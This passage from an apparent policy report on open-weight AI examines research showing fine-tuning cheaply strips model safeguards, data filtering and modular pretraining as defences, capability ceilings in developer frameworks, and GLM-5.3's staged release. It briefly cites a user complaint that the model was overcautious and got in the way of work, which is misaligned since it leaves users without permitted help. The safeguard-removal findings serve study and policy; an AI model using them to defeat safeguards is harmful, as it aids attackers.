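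Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. They ran it five times with different orders, and this change alone could make the defence fail. Chance variation between runs could defeat TAR too. Other small changes also weakened the defences, including a different implementation of the same training procedure and a slightly different format for the test questions.

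The original results were accurate for the attacks the developers tried. But a real attacker can keep changing the settings until something works, so a durability test has to include a similar search. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder for some attackers, and they recommend that developers limit their claims to attacks they have tested thoroughly.

Two years of further work has not solved the problem. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching through many settings for each attack. They scored the results from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model reached at least 0.74. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer,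 but smaller trials found models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters just as easy to tamper with.

Five of the 21 models had special defences. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, against 0.45 for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from failing to follow the answer format. Few developers would accept such a loss for so little protection.

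Some defences did better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. It failed on both models against the full attack. These defences may therefore help against careless or accidental tampering, but a determined attacker can overcome them.

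### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can instead filter the training data to try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might bear on biological threats. In the stricter version, they removed every document with two or more of the keywords, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In the other version, a small classifier model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

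O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than an unfiltered one, with no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this, more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the main alternative defence.

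A serious weakness of filtering is that someone could supply the missing information through a search tool or a folder of papers. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer to a question, it answered about as well as an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, made this attack harder. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

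How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from the information itself or from the model's help in using it. An attacker who can find the relevant paper with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. But a capable model could still explain the paper, connect it with others and help when an experiment goes wrong. These models were too weak to test that kind of help, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they reached 50% on a four-option multiple-choice test and did not teach them to follow instructions.

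Filtering also seems to work only for certain dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to obey harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that results vary with how developers filter. For example, OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences.

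### Filtering larger models and separating their knowledge

Some evidence suggests that filtering suppresses knowledge more effectively as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the useful text around them. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

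The filtered models were also harder to retrain. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many training tokens to restore medical knowledge to a model filtered by token removal as to one treated with a leading method for making trained models forget. But the retraining needed, as a share of original training, fell as models got larger.

The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology, which is close to medicine, but not at other sciences. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers must either leave in some dangerous material or remove some useful material. A vaccine laboratory would probably want much of the virology that a strict filter excludes.

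Newer methods try to keep sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each sensitive field to a shared core. Training on a virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the full model for vetted users of its own service.

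Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked almost as well as filtering the data and required one training run instead of five. Deletion also worked better than filtering when the labels were imperfect. When they labelled only half the data, filtered models performed on the supposedly removed fields as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. Models with deleted modules performed as well as one 60% of the way through, so they still retained considerable knowledge.

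The results provide little evidence about serious attackers. Roland and colleagues allowed about 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect partial recovery with a larger budget. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help someone do harm, and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

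A related method might help developers who have already trained a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable components to a finished model and trains it further so that hazardous knowledge concentrates in them and fades from the original ones. If this withstood strong attacks, developers would not have to repeat pretraining. However, other attempts to remove knowledge from finished models have often left it easy to recover.

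### The cost of breaking the best safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the computing cost at about $200. This is a lower bound on the cost of breaking the safeguard, because the filtered models were still resisting when the attack ended, but it is far below the $1 million to $10 million budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

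Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack and the tests built alongside it had together cost more than $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous data could be harder to assemble because it requires rare expertise. But somebody only has to assemble it once, and a state laboratory may already have it.

Computing also gets cheaper while published weights stay the same. The forum post assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, a safeguard that will cost at least $10,000 to break in three years must cost about $27,000 to break today, more than a hundred times the $200 estimate. If better training methods raise the combined factor to 4.2 a year, the figure is about $740,000. The faster rate may be too pessimistic for an existing model, because many improvements in training only help people who build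 new ones. But those improvements also make a replacement cheaper to train, and an attacker has no reason to spend more than that on breaking a safeguard.

These figures come from a small model, and larger ones should cost more to attack. The post assumes that the cost C follows

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

where N is the number of parameters and C₀ is the known cost for a model of size N₀. If k is 1, the cost rises in proportion to size, so a model with 700 billion parameters would cost about $20,000 to attack, still short of the lower target. If k is 1.5, it would cost about $200,000. The true value is unknown, and larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would make it smaller.

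Even at the higher figure, safeguards would stop only amateurs and small criminal groups. They could still be useful if they gave vaccine makers, DNA suppliers and hospitals a few more years to prepare, but a government could not treat them as protection against a rival state or a well-funded organisation.

### Whether filtering can work for cyber skills

Filtering training data is much less promising against cyberattacks than against biological threats. Some information about making a virus more dangerous appears in a limited set of specialist papers, which a developer can find and remove. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires reading code, working out how it behaves and patiently testing ideas. A model learns these skills from ordinary programming, and customers want them.

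Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity from the rest of a model's knowledge, but they used research papers as their data. A model that predicts security papers badly could still be good at finding errors in code. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful abilities overlap, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats attack and defence in computer security as an unsolved case.

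The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is another reason to doubt that filtering pretraining data is enough, because filtering can't prevent improvements from later training. An attacker can also give a filtered model the security documents it lacks, and filtered models use such documents well.

Developers could still leave out narrow material such as working attack code and avoid training a model to carry out attacks. This might slow down unskilled users, but it would also make the model less useful for investigations like the one at Hugging Face. For cyber skills, governments will have to rely more on capability limits and on time for defenders to prepare than on safeguards inside the weights.

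### Which form of obligation the evidence supports

A duty to test tamper resistance and disclose the results is practical now because Hossain and colleagues have published their tools, so developers and outside testers can use the same attacks and scores. A useful disclosure would give the attacker's budget, the worst result across repeated runs, and the model's general ability before and after the attack. It would not need to explain how the attack worked.

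The tests should cover more than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations, often with far fewer resources. A developer that had to pass only a fine-tuning test might defend only against that and leave the model vulnerable to easier attacks.

For now, most disclosures would show that the safeguards can be removed cheaply. Regulators could still use this information to judge the release by what the model can do without its safeguards, and give no credit for its refusals. Governments that promote open-weight AI have little reason to object to disclosure, although it would not make the model safer.

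Research does not yet support a minimum standard for safeguards against determined attackers. If a government required safeguards to survive a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, some models might pass, but an attacker could run more steps than that in an afternoon. No developer has shown that a strong model's safeguards could withstand an attacker who spends $1 million. A standard against accidental damage is more realistic. A government could require safeguards to survive fine-tuning on harmless data, which would help hospitals and other ordinary users, as long as nobody mistook a pass for protection against malicious fine-tuning.

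Good evidence supports requiring developers to filter specialist biological knowledge out of training data, though it comes mainly from small models and proxy tests. The rule should require developers to make a documented effort and test the results, because nobody can promise that the knowledge will stay out. Filtering takes few resources and still lets users adapt the model to most purposes. Legitimate laboratories could give the model the missing papers themselves, but attackers could do the same.

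The duty would have to apply before pretraining begins. A regulator that first sees a model shortly before release would be too late, unless methods for removing knowledge from finished models improve greatly. The regulator also can't tell from open weights what the developer filtered, so it would need records of the training data. But once a model is public, another government can fine-tune it and check how quickly the knowledge returns.

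Filtering, like a ban, helps little if attackers can download an equally capable unfiltered model from another country. Existing public models will also remain available, so the benefit would grow only as new filtered models became much more capable than the old unfiltered ones.

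## Where a capability ceiling for open release would lie

If a determined attacker can remove a published model's safeguards, the main way left to limit the danger is to limit what the model can do. A capability ceiling does this, and companies have used similar limits for some time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, none of them Chinese.

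These frameworks mostly cover releases of every kind. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) raised the possibility of separate limits for open-sourcing a model. Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu have since tied the publication of weights to a model's capabilities, each in a different way.

### Meta's two frameworks

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent and described "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. It then sorted models into three levels:

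- At the moderate level, the instruction was "Release". The model would not give significant uplift, meaning extra help, towards carrying out a threat scenario.
- At the high level, it was "Do not release". The model "provides significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" but would not make the scenario possible.
- At the critical level, it was "Stop development". The model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta could not reduce the risk.

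Meta attached no numbers to these levels because it thought the science of evaluation was too weak to support them. Senior managers made the final judgement about uplift.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers open and closed releases alike. Some of the changes make the danger levels easier to reach. The first hacking scenario used to involve a fully patched company network with state-of-the-art protection, but now the network needs only security typical of its kind. A model now counts as high risk if releasing it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome".

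Meta softened its instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It may now release such a model once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change is smaller than it sounds, because under the 2025 version staff already had to try to reduce the risk to moderate.

For open weights, the new wording may make no difference. When Meta tests the safeguards of a model it plans to publish, it assumes attackers can train the model further. No known safeguard reliably withstands such attackers, so a high-risk model should fail. However, Meta's sample standard for biology requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical attacks to get around its refusals. A published model could meet that standard, and someone could still fine-tune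 it within hours to stop refusing. Whether Meta has a real ceiling for open release depends on which test it treats as decisive.

The hacking thresholds are more precise. Testers first give the model simple challenges and allow ten attempts at each. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the release until it has run harder tests. The high rating stands if, for example, the model completes an attack on a realistic company network within ten attempts without setting off standard alarms, or if an agent built on the model exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

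Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to meeting the first of these conditions when it completed one attack in the British and American government tests. Those tests did not penalise models for triggering alarms, so nobody knows whether it would have met Meta's condition in full. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Özcan and colleagues had warned a year earlier that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

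A ceiling is also only one influence on what a company publishes. In the same month as its new framework, Meta released Muse Spark without the weights, although SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, found that it trailed the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks. Meta probably withheld the weights more for commercial reasons than because the model was dangerous.

### OpenAI's rule for gpt-oss

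OpenAI's danger levels come from its Preparedness Framework. The framework's second version dates to April 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). For gpt-oss, OpenAI turned its "High" danger level into a release rule by applying it to a maliciously fine-tuned copy of the model.

OpenAI combined this fixed level with a comparison to other open-weight models, and gpt-oss passed both tests. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that passed only one, such as a model above High that was no more capable than a rival's published weights.

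### The green, yellow and red zones

The guidelines that Concordia AI and Zhipu published in November 2026 sort open-weight models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights in full. To qualify, a model must pose a broadly acceptable risk even after someone has removed its refusals or maliciously fine-tuned it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by offering the model through an API while it decides about the weights. In the red zone, which applies "whenever a model crosses domain-specific red lines", the developer suspends release until it has re-evaluated the model.

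Tse and colleagues adapted a general framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and took their red and yellow lines from it. Yellow lines are early warnings. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and they cover cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. One biological red line in version 1.0 was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The framework paired this red line with benchmarks of biological knowledge and research skills.

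That wording would be too loose for a legal limit, because a good microbiology tutor or a good search engine also lowers barriers a little. A regulator would have to specify how far a model may lower them, and for whom.

The effective ceiling for immediate publication in these guidelines is the yellow line, well below the red one, because the usual yellow-zone controls work only on a hosted model. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models, 13 of them open, under version 1.0. None crossed a red line, but the testers could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. If developers had followed the later guidelines and treated that doubt as a warning, they would not have published many of these models immediately.

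Those results are old, and the tests have since become harder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 difficult hacking scenarios. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold by August 2026. A ceiling defined as a score on one test would need recalculating whenever testers replaced that test.

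### Who can move the ceiling

Under all of these rules, the company decides whether it may release its own model. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the danger level, and either of them can approve a release. OpenAI applied its own threshold to gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues let developers weigh the risks and benefits, and expect them to reach different conclusions about the same model.

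The companies can also change their rules. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year and publishes its reasons for each change, so outsiders can see that it removed "Do not release". It also now promises a report on its tests and reasoning for every frontier release. This addresses a complaint by Özcan and colleagues, who found that Meta had published its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. Such reports make it easier to notice when a company breaks its rule, but the company can still change the rule first.

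Even under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories set their own "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how they use them, according to the Future of Life Institute. A government that wanted a firmer ceiling without writing one itself could require developers to register their thresholds before testing begins and apply any later change only to the next model. That would prevent a company from raising a threshold after a model exceeded it in testing, though the company could still set a lenient threshold at the start.

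### Absolute and relative ceilings

An absolute ceiling bars the release of any model above a fixed level of capability. A relative ceiling bars a model only if it would add much to what people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on judging openness by marginal risk. A relative ceiling turns that idea into a rule and is easy to defend in any single case.

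A limit set relative to the best open model can rise with every release. If each new release may exceed the best open model by 10%, the eighth can reach 1.1 to the eighth power, or 2.14 times the starting level, without any developer breaking the rule. Cutting the allowance to 5% only postpones the doubling to the fifteenth release, which would come fairly soon if several companies publish a few models a year each.

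Raman and colleagues accept that comparison with other models can be useful, but they reject a rule that makes each open release depend on the one before, which they call a "slippery slope". A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, which lowers the baseline for comparison, but published weights stay in the baseline permanently.

A relative ceiling blocks sudden jumps. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks on Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32%, so a ceiling 10% above that would have permitted about 35%. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and would have failed. But once Zhipu had published it, the next developer could have released a model scoring almost 60%, above the 57.2% that CAISI recorded for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, though these scores come from different test runs. Any percentage is also arbitrary, since nobody has established that a model with twice the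 score is twice as dangerous.

Meta seems to have noticed a version of this problem. Both of its frameworks cover only catastrophes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them with existing tools. Under the 2025 wording, existing tools could include other companies' AI models, so a rival's reckless release might have put a danger outside the framework's scope. The 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so the baseline doesn't rise with each new model.

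An absolute ceiling has the opposite weakness. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model far above it, everyone else is holding back weights that add little to what attackers already have. One compromise would let developers in that situation match the best published model but never exceed it. Releases under the rule, however many there were, would then not raise the capability of the best published model. The drawback is that whoever breaks the ceiling gets a head start and sets a new limit for everyone, so the compromise would work only if breaking the ceiling carried some other penalty.

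### Whether the ceiling should be lower for open models

Tse and colleagues argue for a lower threshold but don't say how much lower it should be. Raman and colleagues note that Anthropic defined its limit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in terms of human expertise. As a rough guide, they suggest that a model intended for open release should stay well below that limit, perhaps at halfway to expert level.

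Whether gpt-oss meets the halfway rule depends on the test. If a person without training scored close to zero on the long-form biology questions, halfway to the expert baseline would be about 10%, and the fine-tuned model would have exceeded the ceiling. It fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so it may have stayed under the ceiling on that test. A regulator would therefore have to choose the tests before choosing the margin.

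A regulator could also count the same danger twice. Meta uses one set of levels for all models but tests a model more aggressively if it plans to publish the weights, including by fine-tuning it in the dangerous field. The same model can therefore reach the high level when tested for open release but not when tested for closed release. If testers have already measured the worst that fine-tuning can produce, the regulator should not also lower the ceiling to account for it. The regulator still has reason to lower the ceiling somewhat, because a published model reaches more people and nobody can withdraw it.

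The margin should also reflect how uncertain the measurements are. Raman and colleagues describe one option, which is to compare the ceiling with the upper end of the plausible range of uplift instead of the average. If the ceiling were a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial would fall below the ceiling on the average estimate of 1.4 times but exceed it at the upper end of 2.62 times. Raman and colleagues would respond to such an overlap with a larger study. Until someone funded one, the cautious rule would keep the weights private because the uplift was uncertain, and governments that promote open weights would find that hard to accept.

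### Whether the ceiling should rise as defences improve

In principle, the ceiling should rise as defenses improve. A model that can exploit a thousand known flaws is much less dangerous once people have patched them, and instructions for making a virus are less useful if every DNA supplier screens its orders. Tse and colleagues already count societal resilience in their threshold, and they suggest that thresholds for open models could rise over time as outside developers find threats and help to fix them.

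But raising the ceiling is as irreversible as publishing a model. If a government raises it because DNA suppliers have started screening, and some of them later stop, the models released in the meantime remain available. The government should therefore raise the ceiling only once a defence is working and likely to last, not when one is merely promised.

The ceiling may sometimes have to fall. Raman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning becomes cheaper and more people learn to do it, so a level that was safe when only a few laboratories could improve a published model may not stay safe. An annual review could raise or lower the ceiling. Developers have an interest in raising it, which is a good reason to have someone else carry out the review.

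### Why promoting governments would resist

A ceiling would affect only the most capable models, which are the ones governments most want to show off. It would also become more restrictive every year. If an absolute ceiling on cyber capability took effect when open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and closed models kept improving, the gap a year later would be 16 to 19 months. Countries that had built their services on open models would be relying on models that fell steadily further behind those American companies sell through an API.

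A cyber ceiling would have especially large drawbacks because hacking ability overlaps with programming ability. A developer whose model came too close to the limit might have to release one that is worse at programming. This would currently affect Chinese developers first, since they publish the strongest open-weight models, but it would also work against the American plan to overtake them. A relative ceiling would be easier for the Chinese and American governments to accept because it would let open models keep improving, but it would provide poor protection for the same reason.

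Not all Chinese developers and scholars oppose a capability ceiling. Zhipu has endorsed red lines at which it would suspend its own releases, and some scholars want legal limits on the most dangerous models. But Zhipu would decide for itself whether it had crossed a line, and it published GLM-5.3 three months before the guidelines appeared.

### Narrower ceilings

A ceiling that covers fewer dangers would obstruct fewer releases, but which dangers it covers also matters. When the Shanghai AI Lab tested models for persuasion and manipulation in 2025, it placed most of them in the yellow zone because they were good at changing people's minds. A ceiling that included persuasion at that level would therefore apply to ordinary chatbots, and a government could use it against models whose politics it disliked. Loss of control is also a doubtful candidate, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial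 evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely, although they still adopt the red line for it.

Biological weapons are the strongest candidate for a separate ceiling. Raman and colleagues recommend starting with the risks that have the fewest practical defences, and physical defences against such weapons are often slower and more expensive to build than software fixes. Relatively few customers need a model that can help with dangerous pathogens, and filtering the training data can remove much of that knowledge at little cost. A company could therefore stay under the ceiling and still publish its best general model, which would preserve most of the reasons for promoting open weights.

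The ceiling could be narrower still. Meta separates three biological and chemical dangers: helping people with low or moderate skill make known medium-impact weapons, helping skilled groups make known high-impact weapons, and helping skilled groups develop new biological weapons. A government might begin with the high-impact weapons, where a mistake would kill the most people. Meta leaves nuclear weapons out of its thresholds for now because the main obstacle to making them is getting the material, which a model can't supply. The same reasoning would exclude any field where the main obstacle is something other than expert advice.

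The case against a biology-only ceiling is that tests predict harm least well in biology. A low limit might block models that would give novices little practical help, and a high one might miss a model that helps trained biologists. A biology-only ceiling would also not have covered the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, for which the evidence is much more direct. A second narrow ceiling, similar to Meta's test, could cover models that carry out complete attacks on defended networks without human help. Governments that promote open weights would resist this ceiling more strongly than a biological one, because their developers are already close to reaching it.

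## Whether staged release gives defenders enough time

A ceiling on hacking ability would bar some of the open models that governments most want to promote. Staged release still lets developers publish those models, but only after defenders have had a chance to use them. OpenAI tried an early version of this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

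OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, so at each stage it published another set of weights that could not be recalled. Under newer proposals, a developer would expand access to a single model in stages and publish its weights last.

### The steps before publication

In its July 2026 account, Thinking Machines describes four kinds of access that can come before open weights, each with its own purpose:

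- Vetted defenders query the model on the developer's servers. They look for weaknesses in their own systems and patch them before attackers have the same tool.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the model to build tools that detect or block attacks. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by the American military research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
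- Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, which lets them examine the model's weights and internal calculations. They study how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it could become with more training.
- The public uses a monitored service. The developer learns how people try to misuse the model while it can still close accounts and tighten safeguards.

Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning, which it sells, captures most of the benefits of openness, with more risk than a question-and-answer service but less than open weights. Hosted fine-tuning would suit many researchers, but not banks or ministries that want independence from suppliers.

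Defenders learn by using capable models, but each stage of a release also gives access to more potential attackers. Thinking Machines wants developers to widen access only when the evidence supports it, and to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Zhipu used a shorter version of this approach for GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, a tiered programme gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a narrower restriction, covering only the sensitive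 exploit features.

Zhipu opened its API on 19 August, according to 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, which gave the wider public nine days of hosted access before the weights were published. Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals would carry over to the published weights.

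Zhipu also opened a public ledger of flaws that its GLM models had helped to find. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu had disclosed the details of 53. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning that the finders were keeping the details private, normally to let maintainers fix the software first. One security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities another 22%.

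ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists only Chinese universities, security firms and research laboratories as partners. They can find flaws in Android, Windows or Linux, but they generally depend on others to repair those flaws. Zhipu did offer the people who make the repairs some help by launching OpenVuln, which ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes as a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities.

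Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported on 29 August that Zhipu had announced the release of the weights the previous evening, and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) also gives 28 August. A later article by the technology company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives 25 August. It drew on the model's Hugging Face page a week later, so the earlier date may be when Zhipu created the page.

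By 27 August Zhipu had already released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking ability, its release slightly reduced the protection that the delay gave defenders. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, compared with about 94,000 times for the full model.

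### The licence and the missing results

GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The GLM-5.3 licence is nearly identical but adds one condition, which noze describes. It applies to companies that sell others access to run or fine-tune the model and that, together with their affiliates, have had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. These companies must pass a Zhipu security review before any commercial use, and Zhipu decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into a finished product are exempt, and Flash has the plain MIT licence.

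The condition affects the largest cloud companies, which could screen and monitor requests much as Zhipu does, so it might preserve some protection for the many people who use the model through them. It does not affect smaller hosts or anyone who runs the model privately. It may also give Zhipu leverage in negotiations with cloud companies, since Zhipu alone decides whether they pass.

A Zhipu executive said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publication, according to IT之家. But the model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports no findings from that evaluation and no changes made because of it. Its scores on the two main hacking benchmarks are identical to those Zhipu announced on 14 August, so either the company did not repeat those tests on the final model or two weeks of hardening did not change the results.

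Zhipu may have strengthened the refusals. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, the user GrizzlyBear5678 complained that the published model was so cautious that it sometimes got in the way of work. This is one anecdote, and nobody has published a comparison with the 14 August version. In any case, Anthropic's researchers showed in September that the refusals were weak against people trying to get past them.

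The delay still set a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote release guidelines with Zhipu, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay open weights. In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI cyber tools. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict vulnerability discovery, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

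### What defenders can repair in the time

A delay helps against hacking only to the extent that people fix flaws during it. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all known flaws remain unpatched after 30 days and that maintainers keep working at the same rate. The share still open after *t* days is then

(1/2)^(t/30)

After 14 days, 72% of the flaws are still open, compared with 12.5% after 90 days. Extending the delay from 14 to 90 days therefore leaves about a sixth as many flaws for an attacker with the new model to exploit.

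Both periods resemble deadlines that security researchers already use. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, says that certain open-source security mailing lists accept embargoes of at most 14 days, and mentions 90 days for disclosure to the software's developers. Zhipu's wait was as long as the mailing lists' limit.

In practice, repairs appear to be much slower than in the example. The best figures come from Anthropic, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12%, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

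These figures allow only a rough estimate of the speed of repair, because the dashboard does not give the average time since Anthropic reported each flaw. If that average was 100 days, half of the flaws would still be open after about 525 days.

| Delay before publication | Still open if half remain after 30 days (invented) | Still open if half remain after 525 days (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
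| 14 days | 72% | 98% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 89% |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 79% |

A different guess would lead to the same conclusion. If the average were 60 days, a 90-day delay would still leave 82% of the flaws open.

The estimate may be too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Large software companies with security teams may also patch flaws faster than volunteers do. But the estimate could also be too optimistic, because the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, and many users install fixes late or never.

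Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, confirming 94% of those. Giving more defenders the model would add to the backlog unless more people also checked the results and wrote patches.

If maintainers handled Zhipu's reports at a similar pace, most of the embargoed flaws were still unfixed when Zhipu released the weights. The ledger did not reveal the details, but anyone with GLM-5.3 could run it on the same 269 projects and might find many of the same flaws. Bachmeyer (2026), in the same discussion as Dahlman, notes that several groups using AI have independently reported the same flaw while it was under embargo, and that an attacker might find it too.

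Bachmeyer concludes that people should refuse embargoes for flaws found with AI and fix them in public as fast as possible. A developer could follow this advice against secrecy and still withhold the weights. But a public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who are slow to install it at more risk.

Doubling the speed of repairs helps as much as doubling the delay. In the invented example, if maintainers worked twice as fast, a 14-day delay would leave 52% of the flaws open, the same as a 28-day delay at the original speed. A government reluctant to impose a long delay on its developers could instead make them pay for people to check reports and write patches during a short one. Defenders could also start with the critical flaws in the most widely used software, where each repair prevents the most damage.

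### How Glasswing differs

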